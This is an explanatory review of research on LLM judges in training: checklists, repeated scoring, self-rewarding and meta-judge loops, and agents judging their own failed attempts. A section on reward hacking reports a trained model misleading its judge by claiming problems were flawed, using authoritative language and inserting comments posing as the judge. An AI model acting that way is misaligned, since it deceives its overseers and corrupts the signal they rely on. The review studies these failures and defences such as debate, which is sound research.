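Few published training runs change only the number of judge calls. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) includes one such comparison. Its method writes a list of yes-or-no requirements for each instruction. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scores the response from 0 to 100 on each requirement 25 times, and the system averages the scores. Small programs also check some requirements. The system then keeps the 40% of response pairs that differ most on at least one requirement and trains Qwen2.5-7B on them with DPO. The judge is a larger model from the same family as the one being trained, so this is not self-scoring.

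The researchers repeated the procedure with 3, 5 and 10 scores per requirement. Grading took 32, 40 and 72 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, compared with 92 hours for 25 scores. The four resulting models performed about equally well on IFEval and InFoBench, two tests of following instructions. On a third test, FollowBench, gains were less consistent with fewer than 25 scores, and results were markedly worse for instructions about content or a described situation.

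According to the variance formula, averaging three calls already removes two thirds of the noise variance. The comparison shows that going from 3 to 25 calls adds little on most tasks, but it has no run with a single score, so it doesn't show how much the first two extra calls contribute. Its selection rule also favors large differences between scores, so noise might well have harmed a run with one score per requirement more than the cancellation argument suggests.

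The same study shows that averaging helps little when the judge is asked a poor question. In one run, the judge gave each response a single overall score instead of using the checklist, again averaged over 25 samples. The table compares the trained models with the original. The FollowBench column gives the percentage of cases in which a response met every constraint.

| Model | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench |
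|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Trained on overall scores | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| Trained on checklist scores | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

Training on the averaged overall scores made the model slightly worse on all three tests. In one example, the judge gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and a garbled mixture of languages. With the checklist, the same judge gave them 95.2 and 0. The checklist takes more calls because each requirement is scored 25 times, but more calls for overall scores could hardly have separated two responses that both averaged 100.

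Combining different judges has had mixed results in training. Li and colleagues got their best result (69.3%) with a single small judge, compared with 66.2% to 67.7% for five ways of combining five small judges. They evaluated all the setups with that same judge, which may have favored the single-judge setup.

Some systems use disagreement as information instead of averaging it away. Sun and colleagues recommend rewards that reflect a judge's confidence rather than simple votes, though they did not test this. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested a similar idea with pairs of different judge models. Leaving out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed raised the trained model's score on a health benchmark by about 1.6 percentage points. A stricter limit, which removed about 14% of the responses, left too little to learn from. With another pair of judges, replacing whole-number ratings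 with scores weighted by each judge's confidence raised the result from 0.295 to 0.364.

### Reward hacking with eight votes per answer

In reward hacking, a model learns to get high rewards by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), using a reward that already averages repeated judgments. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, while a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. The judge, which stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on each solution. The reward was the share of approvals, so six approvals gave 0.75. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

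The model soon learned to mislead the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. The model claimed that problems were flawed, used authoritative language and inserted comments written as if by the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

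Averaging could not prevent this, because the model had changed the judge's expected verdict. If a trick raises the chance that the judge approves a wrong answer from 30% to 80%, it raises the average reward by 0.5 whether there is one vote or eight. Using a single, noisier vote would not prevent it either, because the noise cancels over many updates while the push towards the trick remains. All the judged runs used eight votes, so the study cannot show whether a different number would have sped up or slowed the hacking.

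The main experiment tested a debate version, in which the same model also plays a critic that argues against the solution. The judge reads the solution and the critique before it votes. The critic's reward is 1 minus the solver's. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak instead of collapsing. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

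| Reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight judge votes, solution only | 72.6% |
| Eight judge votes, solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and a reward based on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because without correct answers nobody can tell when to stop training. They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The solver exploited this judge even sooner, but letting the solver answer the critique partly made up for the judge's weakness.

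Direct comparison worked well against ties in Landesberg's test, but here reward hacking set in faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed one. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and a format that brings out small preferences gives the model being trained more of them to exploit.

Debate has a similar problem. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every prompt, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The results come from mathematics, where a solution's final answer is either right or wrong. Judges may find it harder to resist persuasive but false arguments on questions of taste or value.

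## Repeated judging when the judge itself is being trained

The judge in the debate experiments stayed fixed. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes and scores the answers, so every update that changes the answers also changes the judge. The expected score of a given answer and the judge noise can therefore both change from round to round. Averaging more calls does not make scores from different rounds comparable.

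### Better answers or a more generous judge

Let E₁ and E₂ be the average expected scores under the judges of rounds 1 and 2. The rise in a model's self-scores between the rounds has two parts:

rise = [E₂(new answers) − E₂(old answers)] + [E₂(old answers) − E₁(old answers)].

The first bracket is the improvement in the answers as scored by the new judge, and the second is the change in the judge. Suppose the average score rises from 3.6 to 4.2, but the new judge gives the old answers an average of 4.0. Then the change in the judge accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6-point rise.

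To make this check, researchers have to keep old answers and rescore them enough times to distinguish drift from noise. *Who Drifted* (2026) applies the same idea to judging in general by rescoring identical answers after a change of judge model or a stricter prompt.

The test set should contain answers from several rounds, not only old ones, because even an unchanged judge can become less accurate when the material it judges changes, as *PromptOps* (2026) points out. A judge might easily rank the clumsy answers from an early round but fail on the polished ones from a later round.

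### Training the judge on its own disagreements

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model trains on judging examples only at the start, so any later improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a July 2024 study from Meta, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University, also trains the judge during the loop. It first fine-tunes Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the earlier study's judging examples, then runs four rounds of 5,000 prompts each.

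For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and scores each one eleven times with the same five-point rubric, at a temperature of 0.8. The system drops unreadable or out-of-range scores and averages the rest. This takes 77 judge calls per prompt, or about 385,000 per round, compared with twelve per prompt in the original loop.

The researchers chose eleven calls because that number gave the best correlation with human judgements in early experiments. More calls gave similar or worse correlations. The variance formula predicts little gain beyond eleven calls, which already remove 91% of the noise variance, while 22 would remove 95%. Extra independent calls should not lower the correlation on average, so any decline was probably due to chance.

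To keep answers from growing longer, the system treats all answers with means near the top as equally good and labels the shortest one as preferred, even if another has a higher mean. Likewise, it rejects the longest of the answers near the bottom. In the last round, "near" meant within 40% of the range, so if the means ran from 3.8 to 4.8, every answer with a mean of at least 4.4 counted as a top answer. The rule favors shorter answers but loses some of the precision that the eleven calls provide.

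To train the judge, the system picks the answer to each prompt whose eleven scores have the highest variance. The model then acts as a "meta-judge", reading two of its own judgements of that answer, including the explanations, and deciding which applies the rubric more accurately. Eleven judgements form 55 pairs, and the model compares each pair in both orders, so one prompt can take 110 further calls. Wins in the position that the meta-judge chooses more often get less weight. The system calculates an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each judgement, and the judgements with the highest and lowest ratings form a preference pair. DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the pairs of answers.

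Judge noise is thus also useful here, because it shows which answers are hard for the model to judge. But chance also affects which answer has the highest variance estimate. Even if the noise were normally distributed and equally large for all seven answers, the highest of the seven estimates would be about 1.7 times the true variance. This does little harm, since the meta-judge only needs judgements that differ.

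### Better answers, but no lasting gain in judging

The table shows each round's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length. The other columns show how often the model's averaged scores ranked two answers in the same order as GPT-4 or people did, with ties counted as half.

| Stage | Win rate | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.5% | 51.5% | 63.2% |
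| Round 1 | 27.9% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 32.7% | 55.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 35.5% | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 39.4% | 57.4% | 63.0% |

The answers clearly improved by GPT-4's standard. A loop with the same length rule but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so training the judge accounts for about 4 of the 14 points gained. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, the loop with the meta-judge ended at 29.1% and the one without it at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

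The evidence for better judging is weaker. The comparison with GPT-4 covers only 170 pairs, which gives each percentage a standard error of almost 4 points. Agreement with people peaked after round 2 and then fell back to its starting level. People wrote the answers being judged in that test, so it measures judging in general, and the researchers suspect that agreement fell because the judge had adapted to text written by models. Judge noise can explain little of the changes in agreement, because every score in both tests was already the mean of eleven evaluations.

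The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, but the win rate rose another 7 points in the last two. A model's answers can evidently keep improving for a while without a better judge.

### How the scores drifted towards the maximum

The meta-judge developed strong biases. It chose the judgement with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second. When both judgements gave the same score, it initially chose the one shown first in 48% of cases, and later in 88%.

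At 98%, the judge learns little from the training pairs except to give higher scores. In a test on answers written by the original Llama model, the mean score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds of judge training. Training did not change these answers, so the whole rise was due to the judge.

Training of this kind can reduce judge noise while making the scores less accurate. Suppose an answer deserves a 3 because of a flaw that the judge detects in half of its calls. The judge gives a 3 when it detects the flaw and a 5 when it doesn't, so the expected score is 4 and the noise variance is 1. A meta-judge that always prefers the higher score rewards the judgements that missed the flaw. If this raises the share of 5s to 90%, the noise variance falls to 0.36, but the systematic error grows from 1 to 1.8.

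The top of the scale also limits how much scores can differ. If scores lie between 0 and 5 and have a mean of m, their total variance, which includes both judge noise and the differences between answers, cannot exceed m(5 − m). This limit is 3.69 for a mean of 4.1 and 1.41 for a mean of 4.7.

The researchers report that the five-point scale often produced ties, which made careful averaging necessary, and that improvements became harder to detect as scores approached 5. Although the rubric asks for whole numbers, the judge also began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, which preserved some distinctions near the top of the scale.

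### Telling a reliable judge from a collapsed one

Closer agreement between repeated scores can mean different things. The table shows three possible results of training a judge whose noise initially has a standard deviation of 0.8. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the expected scores of different answers to one prompt.

| Judge | Noise | Spread | Reliability of one score | Correlation of expected scores with quality | Correlation of one score with quality |
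|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Less noise | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| Collapsed scores | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Consistent mistakes | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.3 | 0.23 |

The collapsed judge's repeated scores agree most closely, but its reliability is the lowest because the differences between its scores for different answers have shrunk even more than the noise. Measuring the spread of scores on a fixed set of answers reveals this problem but not consistent mistakes, because the judge that makes them has the same noise and spread as the one that really improved. Telling those two apart requires an outside standard, such as human ratings, a different judge or answers that a program can check. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term "meta-evaluation drift" for judging that becomes consistent with itself while moving away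 from human judgement.

Repeated training can improve a model's general ability to judge responses, as measured by independent benchmarks. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a model for four rounds to judge answers about images. Its results on two such benchmarks improved by 10% on average in the first round and by about 3% in each later round.

The spread of scores in a training loop can also shrink because the answers become more alike. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to score the preferred and rejected answers from a self-rewarding Llama 3.1 8B. Over the rounds, the gap between the two sets of scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. GPT-4o mini did not change, so changes in the judge cannot explain the result. If the gap in Llama's own expected scores shrank as much and its scoring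 noise stayed the same, it would need 81 times as many scoring calls to rank the pairs as reliably as before.

However, *EvoRS* (2026) reports that the scores of later answers fall within a narrower range even when the scorer is fixed. In the Llama loop, the model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar, which supports the view that the answers themselves converged.

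The method in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* widens the real quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of measuring a small gap more precisely. It takes the rejected answer from the initial model if that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. For the preferred answer, it trains a temporary next version of the model and uses that version's best answer if it scores higher than the current model's best. With similar computation, the method reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding.

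### Freezing the judge

A training loop can keep its judge from drifting by using a frozen copy of the initial model as the judge. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, compared a frozen judge with one that changes during training, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The judge described what each answer lacked, and a separate model calculated the score as the similarity in meaning between the answer and this critique.

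After training, the researchers compared each model with the original on 1,000 prompts. The model trained with the frozen judge won 52.0% of the time, and the one trained with the changing judge won 51.3%. The standard error is about 1.6 points, which is too large to tell which is better. A model trained on random scores won 49.9% of the time, so neither judge had a clear effect.

The experiment also shows that a low tie rate is limited evidence that scores are better for training. Ordinary scores from 1 to 10 tied 42.8% of the answer pairs, while the similarity scores tied only 2.0%. Yet the model trained on the ordinary scores won 50.1% of the time, not significantly less than the others. Scores can avoid ties without measuring quality, since even random numbers with many decimal places would almost never tie.

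### Disagreement as a warning

Agreement is a useful check, but using it as a training reward is risky. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that the majority-vote reward in test-time reinforcement learning favors the answers the model already gives most often, so training collapses onto its initial majority answer. *Co-RL* (2026) reports this kind of collapse after prolonged training. These results concern votes on answers, but a judge trained only to agree with itself could fail in the same way.

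*CREAM* uses disagreement to weaken the training signal. It was designed for models with about 7 billion parameters, whose prompted self-scores were so poor that training on them lowered performance from the first round. Instead of using a judging prompt, it scores an answer by

log π(y) − log π₀(y),

which measures how much more likely training has made the answer than it was under the initial model. The calculation involves no sampling, so disagreement between rounds reflects changes in the model rather than judge noise.

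The current and previous versions of the model each rank five answers to every prompt. Let C be the average share of answer pairs that both versions put in the same order. The loss for a preference pair is then

C · loss(preferred, rejected) + (1 − C) · loss(rejected, preferred),

where "loss" is the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing its σ term towards 1, while this mixture is smallest when the σ term equals C. At C = 0.5, the model learns no preference at all.

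In the ordinary loop with Llama 3, C was 0.39 for the first comparison of successive versions and 0.46 for the second, both below the 0.5 that random rankings would give. With *CREAM*, C was 0.73 and then 0.92. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics after two rounds.

| Training | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None on self-scores | 80.2% | 49.4% |
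| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| *CREAM* with a value of C set by hand | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| *CREAM* | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| Outside scoring model, with correct answers | 82.1% | 59.4% |

*CREAM* prevented the sharp decline in Llama 2, but the hand-set value did nearly as well, so most of the benefit came from softening the labels rather than from using C to set the amount. The high consistency is also weaker evidence than it looks, because softer labels probably change the model less, which makes successive versions more alike. The model's rankings were still right in at most 70% of cases. And because C is one average over all prompts, the method softens the labels of all pairs equally instead of softening only the disputed ones.

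*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the preferences a model gives through a judging prompt with those derived from the same model using *CREAM*'s probability-based score. In an ordinary self-rewarding loop with Mistral-7B, the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of answer pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

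Their method penalizes the model when the two predictions differ. The model could avoid the penalty by giving both answers a 50% chance on every pair, but like scoring everything 4, this would not show which answer is better, so a further term favors confident predictions. Preference training uses only pairs on which the two predictions agree. The system averages the model's probabilities over two wordings of the judging prompt, each with the answers in both orders, which can reduce errors due to wording and order.

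After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding ended at 10.7%, about where it began, and a loop with an outside scoring model reached 15.9%. When the researchers repeated the last round, the win rate was 23.8% without the multiple judging prompts and 22.4% without the selection of agreed pairs. The gains are large, but checking whether two scores from one model agree cannot reveal a false belief that affects both.

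### Agents that judge their own work

Some 2026 systems use self-judging only for questions that an automatic test leaves open. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) trains software agents that attempt each programming task eight times. An attempt earns 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails, so the model learns nothing from a task when all eight attempts fail.

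The current model therefore compares failed attempts in pairs, judging which made more useful progress and whether its preference is slight, clear or strong. The system combines these judgments into one score per attempt, ignores small differences and adds between −0.15 and +0.15 to the reward. Even if the judge drifts, a failed attempt can never receive a higher reward than one that passes the tests.

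Eight failed attempts give 20 comparisons, with each attempt appearing in five. An attempt's score therefore combines several judge calls, but each call normally involves a different opponent. Early trials in which the model graded each attempt separately against a rubric showed no clear improvement.

After 400 steps of training on both test results and its own judgements, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 34.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% when it trained on test results alone. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 35.5% and 34.4% after 270 steps, a difference that could be due to chance. Random adjustments in the same range did not help the smaller model, which suggests that its judgements were informative. Self-judging made training take about 20% longer.

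Wu and colleagues also checked the judge during training. Every ten steps, they had an outside model, Kimi K2.5, repeat 200 of the comparisons. Agreement, measured by macro F1, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, where random choices would score about 0.5 and perfect agreement 1. It declined somewhat towards the end. Without repeated calls on the same pairs, we cannot tell whether the judge became noisier or its expected verdicts changed. The attempts may also have become harder to compare. The agreement in the middle of training may itself be higher than a typical self-judge would achieve, because this judge was given a correct solution that the agent did not have.

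The models in *S3Gym* scored their own moves without seeing the games' rewards. The study compared self-scores with rewards for 116,117 moves by seven models. The two agreed on whether a move earned anything 50% of the time in a chess-based game and 88% of the time in Plants vs. Zombies. The higher figure is partly due to the many moves that earned nothing. In the chess-based game, 37% of all moves earned no reward but received a positive self-score.

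Better self-scoring did not lead to better play. Its correlation with improvement at the next test was −0.01. In these runs, the models saw their earlier moves and self-scores in the prompt, but their parameters did not change.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on games it had played and scored itself, and tested it after each of 19 updates. Its score in a game about trust rose from 0 to as high as 30, while its scores in three other games stayed at 0. Its score in Plants vs. Zombies fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and never recovered. Wrong self-scores, the stricter rules of the test games, or both may have caused the decline.
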